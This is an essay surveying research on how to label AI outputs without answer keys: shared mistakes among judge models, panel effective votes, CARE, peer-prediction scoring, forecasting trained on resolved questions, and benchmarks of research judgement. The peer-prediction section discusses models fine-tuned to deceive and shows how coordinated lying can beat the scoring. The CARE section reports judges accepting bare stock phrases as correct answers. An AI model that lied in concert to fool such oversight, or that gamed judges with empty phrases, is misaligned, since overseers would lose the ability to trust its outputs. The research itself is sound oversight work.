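*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, using existing results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

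Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes with each other, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, had no publicly stated connection but gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

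A judge that would have made a mistake itself is likely to approve it in another model's answer. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges marked written answers without a reference. They measured how similar two models are by

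(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their mistakes were independent. Without this correction, any two accurate models would look similar simply because both are usually right. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that is because the more similar models were often better, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller sibling Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

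Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improves more when the two are less similar. They too report that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so replacing every judge with a more capable one could make the judges' errors less independent.

Newer models still share mistakes, even when their designs differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two classifiers, which output only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, with three language models that reason before judging. The judges graded essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, among other things, against written criteria. On the most confident mistakes of one classifier, Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts were the same wrong answer, compared with 50.3% if the mistakes had been independent. For the other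 classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

In these tests, using a cheap classifier first and passing uncertain cases to a language model saved money, but accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with cut-offs chosen using the true labels. A "mistake" here means a disagreement with human raters. Most of the judges gave lower grades than the raters, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention.

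### Nine judges worth two votes

We can express the cost of shared mistakes as a number of votes. If n judges are equally accurate and each pair's mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the average of their votes is as noisy as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. When ρ is 0, this is n. When ρ is 1, every judge makes the same mistakes and the panel is worth a single vote.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. In three tests, the models judged how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models judged which of two chat responses was better.

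| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On RewardBench the average correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth less than 2.3 votes. For comparison, the mistakes shared by judges 1 and 2 in the earlier example correspond to a correlation of only 0.25.

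Unanimous verdicts were also much less reliable than they looked. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges would be unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. A detector trained on unanimous verdicts as labels would learn the mistakes that all nine judges share.

The obvious ways of making the panel more diverse didn't work. Keeping one model per company lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar mistakes, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

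More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below the majority vote. Weighting judges by their true accuracy, which requires labels, raised the score to just 72.2%. Kohli's nine judges were all about equally accurate, so reweighting them couldn't change much. Weaver's judges differed in accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. The average correlation between the scores of Weaver's judges was also only about 0.03, although correlations between scores aren't directly comparable to correlations between mistakes.

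Some of the shared mistakes may not be mistakes, since people disagree about many of these sentences. But even on the MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests had short answers from a fixed list. Judges of long essays might share more or fewer mistakes.

### Modelling what the judges have in common

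If the shared mistakes have a common cause, a developer may be able to estimate its effect and remove it. In the three-judge example, the agreement of 0.60 between judges 1 and 2 consisted of 0.48 from the truth and 0.12 from something else. Three judges provide too little information to separate these two parts, but additional judges provide more.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume that each judge's score depends on the true quality of the work and on other hidden factors, such as a preference for long answers. Their method measures how each pair of judges' scores vary together after accounting for the other judges' scores, then splits this pattern into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges. One version, for numerical scores, treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores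 follow it. Another version, for yes-or-no judgements and preferences, sorts the judges into three roughly independent groups and uses the agreement among all three to separate quality from a second hidden factor.

CARE was tested on 12 datasets, with between 11 and 20 small open models as judges. It had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest reduction in error was 26.8%, compared with a majority vote. Compared with the best alternative on that dataset, the reduction was about 8%.

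The table shows the accuracy of four methods on some of the other datasets, most of which ask which of two texts people prefer.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE, first version | CARE, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Better of two chat responses | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Preferred Reddit reply | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
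| Better of two summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The better version of CARE beat every other method on five of the six datasets of this kind. But a developer without labels wouldn't know which version was better, and on the Reddit replies the first version did worse than all other methods tested. Dawid and Skene's method was also erratic, scoring 15 percentage points lower than a plain vote on the chat responses.

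CARE can suggest what the shared bias is. On a set of peer reviews, one hidden factor had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, so the judges may have been rewarding length. In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave judges the correct answer to a question and a response that contained only a stock phrase. A majority of judges accepted the phrase "Thought process:" as correct 67.4% of the time, while CARE never did. With the single word "Solution", CARE reduced false acceptances only from 55.8% to 37.1%.

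The weak point of CARE's first version is its assumption that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If they all respond more to polish than to correctness, it will treat polish as quality and discard correctness as a bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when this seems likely. That helps if polish doesn't mislead the human raters too.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

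The methods so far need votes that a program can count, which doesn't work for essays or research plans because no two will match word for word. Peer prediction can handle long answers because it scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what others wrote. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it from economics, where researchers developed it to get people to answer honestly when nobody could check their answers.

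Each round has three roles. The source is the model whose answer is being scored, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a third model, which can be small. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

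added up over all the targets and experts. The models take turns in each role, so a model doesn't know when it is writing as a source.

Suppose the question is whether a proof is flawed. Before reading the source's answer, the expert assigns a 50% chance that the target said "flawed" and a 50% chance that it said "sound". Honest models agree on such questions 80% of the time, so after reading the source's answer, the expert assigns an 80% chance that the target said the same. If the target did, the source's score is log₂(0.8/0.5), or +0.68. If not, the score is log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32.

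Now take a source that believes the proof is flawed. An honest target will say "flawed" with probability 80%, so the source can expect these average scores:

| What the source writes | Average score |
|---|---|
| "Flawed", as it believes | +0.28 |
| Something vague that tells the expert nothing | 0 |
| "Sound", which is a lie | −0.92 |

The scoring doesn't reward a model for avoiding criticism with vague answers. A developer can use the scores to train the models, or train a detector with the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as examples of good and bad work.

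Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that a model can't expect a higher score by lying or withholding information if all the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives them a higher expected score. The proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. A second theorem shows that honesty is still approximately the best strategy when the models start with different beliefs, as long as the differences are limited and there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same broad population.

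Neither theorem covers coordinated lying between models. If the source and target in the example both give the opposite of their honest answers, they still agree 80% of the time and earn 0.28 on average.

"Truthful" here also means reporting what one believes, even if that belief is false. Suppose this proof has a subtle gap that most models miss, so that the target has an 80% chance of saying "sound". The expert doesn't know that this proof is unusual. A source that spots the gap and says "flawed" will now average −0.92, and a source that misses it will average +0.28. The scores are exactly reversed, and a developer who trained on them would teach the detector to miss the gap.

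### Testing peer prediction

The experiments used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects, with typical answers of 300 to 1,000 words. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge worked less well. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not learned to deceive, so the experiment shows only that the method can repair a model trained to deceive.

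Peer prediction distinguished honest models from deceptive ones better when the expert was much weaker than the models. It still worked when the models were over 100 times the expert's size, whereas ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps more and a lying one does more damage.

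The method did less well at identifying correct answers. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19, though correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower. A model of the same size used as an ordinary judge reached 0.24. A developer would need some questions with checkable answers to find out which experts work.

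To see what happens when several participants mislead the expert in the same way, Qiu and colleagues told one, two or three of four models to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but deceptive models scored higher once there were two of them. With a smaller, 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

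These models lied because they were told to, and the paper doesn't directly test what happens when most participants share an honest mistake. The closest evidence comes from the results by subject. Across models and topics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. Widely shared misconceptions would produce a negative correlation like that, though Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models' prior beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics. Whatever the cause, the method did worst in some of the subjects where an answer key is hardest to get.

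### Deciding whether to trust a judge with no reference data

A developer with only one judge may want to know whether to believe it. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (De Wynter, 2025) proposes a test for this called the No-Data Algorithm. The test is based on zero-knowledge proofs, in which someone shows that they know a secret by answering challenges that would be hard to pass without it.

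The test assumes that the right label depends on a known rubric. The rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a rule combines the results into a label. The judge sees the criteria and claims to know the rule. For each piece of work, the test goes as follows:

1. The judge produces a second, similar example and gives it the label that it believes the original should have. It can't change either of them afterwards.
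2. A verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One checks that parts of the second example meet the same individual criteria as parts of the original. The other checks that the full list of results is identical for both.
3. If the judge fails, the test stops and records a failure. If it passes, they play another round.

A bluffing judge may be able to prepare an example that passes one of the challenges, but not both. De Wynter puts its chance of getting through r rounds at (1/4)ʳ, or about 1.6% for three rounds. After testing the judge on many pieces of work, the developer uses its success rate as a measure of trust. The algorithm can also reverse some of the labels on which the judge failed.

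De Wynter applied the test to a language model that labeled text in West Frisian. The method is meant for cases like this, where the criteria are clear but labeled examples are scarce. It is less suited to an essay or a research plan, because people disagree about the criteria, and the verifier would have to decide whether each one is met. When the real criteria are unknown, a developer can write a substitute rubric, but the guarantee then covers only how well the judge follows that rubric.

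## Forecasts that have resolved

Forecasting needs no panel of judges, because the answer eventually becomes public. A developer can make an answer key by waiting:

1. Fix a date and collect only the information that was available then.
2. Ask the model for the probability of an event that a later date will settle.
3. Wait for the outcome, or use a past question whose outcome the model doesn't know.
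4. Score the probability against the outcome, and use the score to train the model.

The resulting model estimates how likely a claim about the future is to be wrong. It can also check other people's forecasts. If a report gives a law a 70% chance of passing and a model with a good record gives it 30%, the report's forecast is worth rechecking.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Let p be the forecast probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score for one forecast is (p − y)², and lower is better. The logarithmic score is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't, and higher is better. It is the negative of the usual training penalty for a detector.

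| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Suppose the event's true chance is q. The expected Brier score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second term is zero only when p equals q. The expected log score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), and its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is also zero only at p = q. A forecaster who believes the chance is q therefore does best on either score by reporting q. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules.

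Some reasonable-looking scores reward overconfidence. Suppose a forecast of probability p earns p points if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't. When the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast earns 0.58 points on average, but a forecast of 100% earns 0.70. Training on this score would teach a model to forecast only 0% or 100%.

The Brier and log scores, both proper, differ mainly in how much they penalize confident mistakes. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, but the log score has no lower limit, so a single forecast of 0 for an event that happens would outweigh all the other forecasts.

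### What one outcome can show

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected Brier score only (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 worse than one who says 70%. On any single question, the forecaster who says 60% scores worse by 0.07 if the event happens, but better by 0.13 if it doesn't, which is 30% of the time.

The standard deviation of this difference is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. For the average gap of 0.01 to reach two standard errors, we need

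n = (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340

independent questions. Questions about the same election or the same war are not independent, so in practice it may take more.

A resolved forecast is of limited use for training an error detector. If a law with a 70% chance of passing fails, 70% was still the best forecast available. A developer who labelled forecasts "wrong" whenever the less likely outcome occurred would mislabel 30% of perfect forecasts like this one. Developers can use outcomes to grade a forecaster over hundreds of questions, but they can't use one outcome to show that the reasoning behind a forecast was faulty.

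Training can still work because it averages over thousands of questions. Bad reasoning scores well on some of them but poorly on more, as long as the scoring rule is proper and the training method doesn't distort the scores.

### Training on markets and generated questions

For *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned, gave a probability, and received the negative Brier score as its reward. A second round of training added 100,000 questions generated by a program.

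A common training method, GRPO, made the model overconfident. GRPO generates several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division causes the overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the group contains only two forecasts, 0.9 and 1.0. If the event happens, the forecast of 1.0 scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the forecast of 1.0 scores worse by 0.19, so 0.9 is the better forecast on average. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the better-scoring forecast +1 and the other −1, regardless of the gap between them. The forecast of 1.0 gets +1 nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

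With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were in those two tenths. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also drops the division, to keep the scoring rule's incentives intact.

With the unmodified reward, some models also started writing gibberish or switching between English and Chinese mid-sentence, so Turtel, Franklin and colleagues subtracted points for this. Such additions could in principle distort the incentive to be honest, but *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a reward for using the right format doesn't change the best forecasting policy.

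*Future-as-Label*, by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and far fewer questions. A program wrote 5,120 training questions from news published before a cut-off date, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked up the outcomes in later sources. The reward was the log score, with forecasts restricted to the range 0.001 to 0.999. The table gives results from both projects. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

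| Test | Brier score before and after training | Calibration error before and after | Brier score of a comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model on 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) |
| 32B model on 500 generated questions | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) |
| 32B model on 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |

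The 0.190 score comes from combining seven forecasts per question. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 on the same questions, which is still much better.

The 32B model's starting Brier scores were hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Much of its improvement may be a correction of overconfidence. On the Metaculus questions, an average calibration gap of 0.218 adds at least 0.047 to the Brier score, and the total improvement was 0.068. A developer could correct some of that overconfidence with less computation by fitting a simple formula that pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for a comparison of training and this kind of correction with the same data and amount of computation. The difference matters for error detection because a formula that preserves the order of the forecasts doesn't help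 the model tell true claims from false ones.

### Open-ended questions from the news

Yes-or-no questions give noisy rewards, because a model with bad reasoning can be right half the time. Chandak, Goel and colleagues therefore built OpenForesight, the training set for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, from questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. One model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. A second model checked that each question was forward-looking and had one clear answer in its article, then picked the best question from each article. After all the filters, 52,183 questions remained.

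The model gives one answer and the probability q that it is correct. Its Brier-style reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. This is a proper score, but it gives a model little reason to guess at hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model reports that chance accurately, while "Unknown" with a probability of 0 earns 0. About 40% of the time, a model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence.

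Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding a point for a correct answer. The guess now scores 0.11 on average instead of 0.01, and because the extra point doesn't depend on q, the model still does best by reporting q honestly. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Rewarding only correct answers, with no Brier term, made the probabilities so poor that the average score was below zero, which is what a model gets for expressing no confidence.

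The model also received up to five extracts from news articles. Such extracts raised accuracy by 9 to 18% for a range of models. The final 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though some other large models were more accurate than it was.

The two research groups report different results from repeating training questions. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues showed each question to the model only once, in date order, and report that repeated passes led to severe overfitting. Chandak and colleagues went through their data five times and found no notable benefit from date order, and their model still improved on later questions. Their dataset was more varied, and open-ended answers may be harder to memorise than "yes" or "no", but neither group tested whether these differences explain the results.

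### Training on tomorrow's events

All three projects used past questions and supplied the evidence. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models on events that had not yet happened and had them search for evidence themselves. Each evening, the system drew up 500 questions from 72 websites about events due to be settled the next day. The model had to search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stored the model's full searches and reasoning, looked up the outcome the following evening, scored the forecast with the negative Brier score, and updated the model.

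Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained this way for eight days. Han and colleagues then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration all generally improved with more training.

However, the models could read prediction-market prices during their searches, and Han and colleagues did not measure how much this helped. Part of what the models learned may have been to find a market and copy its price, which would not help on a question that has no market.

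### When later information leaks in

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates the cutoff date for information a forecast may use from the date when the model's training data ends. If the event resolved before the training data ends, the model may be reproducing the outcome from that data. A low error rate on such questions doesn't prove leakage, because the model also has legitimate knowledge that becomes more outdated with time.

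Search can also leak outcomes. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out that date filters rely on unreliable information about when a page was written, so later text gets through. Telling the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date doesn't work either, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

The question can also give away the answer. More than 40% of the questions selected for OpenForesight contained the answer word for word, despite instructions to avoid this. Chandak and colleagues had a model rewrite those passages and discarded any question that still contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the forecasting model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

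The projects took different precautions. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues tested only on forecasts made after every training question had resolved, and used OpenAI's o3 to remove test questions whose headlines revealed too much. Chandak and colleagues replaced live search with fixed monthly news archives, and used only news from at least a month before each question resolved. Han and colleagues avoided the problem altogether because nobody knew the outcomes when the forecasts were made.

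*Future-as-Label* relies on the claim that all its training events happened after the model's knowledge cut-off. But Chandak and colleagues, who also used Qwen3 models, note that Qwen3 has no official cut-off date. They treated the April 2025 release of the weights as the only safe boundary for testing, whereas the *Future-as-Label* tests include forecasts dated from February 2025. The untrained model had the same memory, so leakage wouldn't automatically explain the gain, but it could explain some of it if training taught the model to rely on what it remembered.

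### Questions that resolve early

Using only resolved questions can bias the data even when nothing leaks. Suppose a developer in June collects 1,000 questions about whether something will happen by December. Of these, 200 will end in "yes", and 100 of those events have already happened. The other 900 questions are still open. Every resolved question therefore has the answer "yes", although the true rate is 20%.

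To prevent this, Turtel and colleagues limited their Polymarket test set to questions originally scheduled to close before they assembled the data. They describe no such rule for the training questions. OpenForesight has a related problem that is harder to remove, because each question comes from an article reporting the outcome. For example, a forecaster can infer from a question about who will become prime minister by 17 July that someone will probably take office by then.

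*FutureWorld* discarded an average of 35.65% of its questions because no answer was available when the system checked. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and some websites were slow to publish. If delays are more common for certain kinds of event, the model learns less about those. It also learns nothing about questions that take longer than a day to resolve. The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* covered days or weeks, so neither project offers much practice at judging a five-year plan.

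### Errors that forecasters share

A developer might hope to label unresolved questions by averaging the forecasts of several models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without web search. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges, three such forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3.)

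The correlation overstates how much the models share faults. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose every event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each forecast 0.5 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, even though their departures from the best forecast are unrelated.

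The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would keep most of that bias. These are old models, and newer ones with search may behave differently.

Spiro's data also shows how much leakage could matter. He flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models were right and almost certain. Excluding them worsened GPT-4o's Brier score from 0.183 to 0.242, close to what guessing would score. That change overstates the effect of leakage, since some of those questions were probably just easy, and removing a model's best answers always worsens its score.

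### How models compare with expert forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Institute cautions that it last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

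Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that those people worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and update them. It also questions whether the AI systems add anything to the market prices they see. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that had beaten the market price by more than chance could explain, given the number of tests. The superforecaster median hadn't either, so this is a limitation of the benchmark as much as of the AI systems.

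Tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus use fresh human forecasts and hide them from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots scored 20.0 points per question below a team of ten professionals. Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, which is far from statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.1 points below the professionals, so adding weak forecasters lowered the score.

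I think the best AI systems are now about as good as expert humans on short-term questions with clear outcomes. Their performance doesn't show how much training on resolved questions contributed. The descriptions of Cassi's system and of GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring 2026, are mostly about searching for evidence and combining several models.

### Questions that will never resolve

The most direct evidence that forecasting training helps on other tasks comes from OpenForesight. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model was better calibrated on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test academic subjects. None of these benchmarks involve predicting the future, so the model seems to have learned something general about how likely its answers are to be right.

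All three benchmarks have answer keys, though, and the model judged its own short answers, whereas an error detector for essays has to find faults in someone else's long argument. Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

Even a change in question format can limit the benefit of training. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on yes-or-no questions, its score on open-ended ones rose only from −0.009 to 0.004, compared with 0.086 after training on open-ended questions. Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve performance on yes-or-no questions either. In *FutureWorld*, by contrast, models trained on yes-or-no questions also improved on multiple-choice and numerical ones, but that test covered only five days, with at most 50 questions a day.

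Many judgements about research or policy are conditional, such as what will happen if a government adopts a certain law. If the government doesn't adopt the law, the forecast never gets a label. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told him they expect gradual improvement, and that the systems are probably still behind top superforecasters.

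Causal questions are even harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This provides an answer key, but only for causal forecasts about the game.

Skill may also vary by subject. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One such miss proves little, as the calculation with 340 questions shows, but a run of misses in the same direction is harder to explain as bad luck. A good overall record can hide a weakness like this, and the developer wouldn't discover it on questions that never resolve.

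## Research judgement learned from later results

Research ideas can get labels from later evidence, much as forecasts get theirs from events. One kind of evidence is the result of trying the idea, such as a new method's benchmark score. The other is how the field received the work, as shown by its citations and the journal that published it. Experimental results are better evidence that an idea works, but many fields have no benchmarks, while nearly every published paper has a citation count.

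### Predicting which idea will work

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained small models to predict which of two methods would score higher on a benchmark. Their examples came from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. A language model described the goal of each language-processing benchmark and the idea behind each method, leaving out results, names and dates. They used the rankings to label each pair of methods. After dropping pairs with close scores, they had 10,619 pairs for training and 869 for testing.

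Each model judged every test pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and always choosing the first idea scores zero.

| Model | Language-processing pairs | Newer pairs from other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, reasoning first | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 30.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% |
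| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% |

Some of the improvement comes from learning to ignore the order of the ideas. The trained models also had an advantage in the first test because its ideas were new but its benchmarks were not, so a model could learn from the training pairs what kind of method tends to win on a given benchmark. In the other areas, which included speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the lead over GPT-5 shrank from 16 points to at most three. Better evidence of transfer comes from a test set that another group built from different ideas, where the best trained model scored 67.5% and GPT-4.1 with access to retrieved papers scored 51.4%.

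The models' explanations were less reliable than their verdicts. One version stopped reasoning partway through training but was still rewarded for using the right format. Another often gave superficial reasons, such as calling an idea "more recent" even though the descriptions had no dates.

The labels can also mislead, because a benchmark score measures only one implementation of an idea. An idea may have won because its inventors used a larger model or spent longer tuning it.

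### Choosing experiments and predicting their results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with human experts at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks and keep them private so that no model can train on them. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent always runs the experiments, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

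The main measure is how much compute each side needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably chooses experiments better than these experts on similar tasks.

All eight tasks have a quick and reliable score, which most research lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four tasks without telling the model how they would score its work. In these versions, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0, an earlier model, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

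In a separate test, models predict the result of an experiment before it runs, which is closer to what an error detector for research plans would have to do. The test uses 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The model reads the proposed experiment and the scores of earlier ones in the same run, then predicts the new score. Jaffe and Sherburn divide the prediction's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. If scores had been changing by 0.02 and the prediction is off by 0.01, the scaled error is 0.5. They cap each scaled error at 2 so that a few very inaccurate predictions don't dominate the average.

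A model could look accurate just by copying a recent score, so two naive methods serve as baselines. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561. To measure how much error is unavoidable, 24 of the experiments were run nine more times each with new random seeds. Even a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would have an error of about 0.211.

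Models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, with an error of roughly 0.41. They may be slightly closer to the limit than that, because the repeated runs didn't capture differences in how the coding agent might implement the same description.

This noise also affects training labels. If the results of two ideas differ by less than the variation between identical runs, the label "A beat B" is nearly random. The best human experts in TasteVal measured this variation in their first experiment and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

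### Turning citations into preferences

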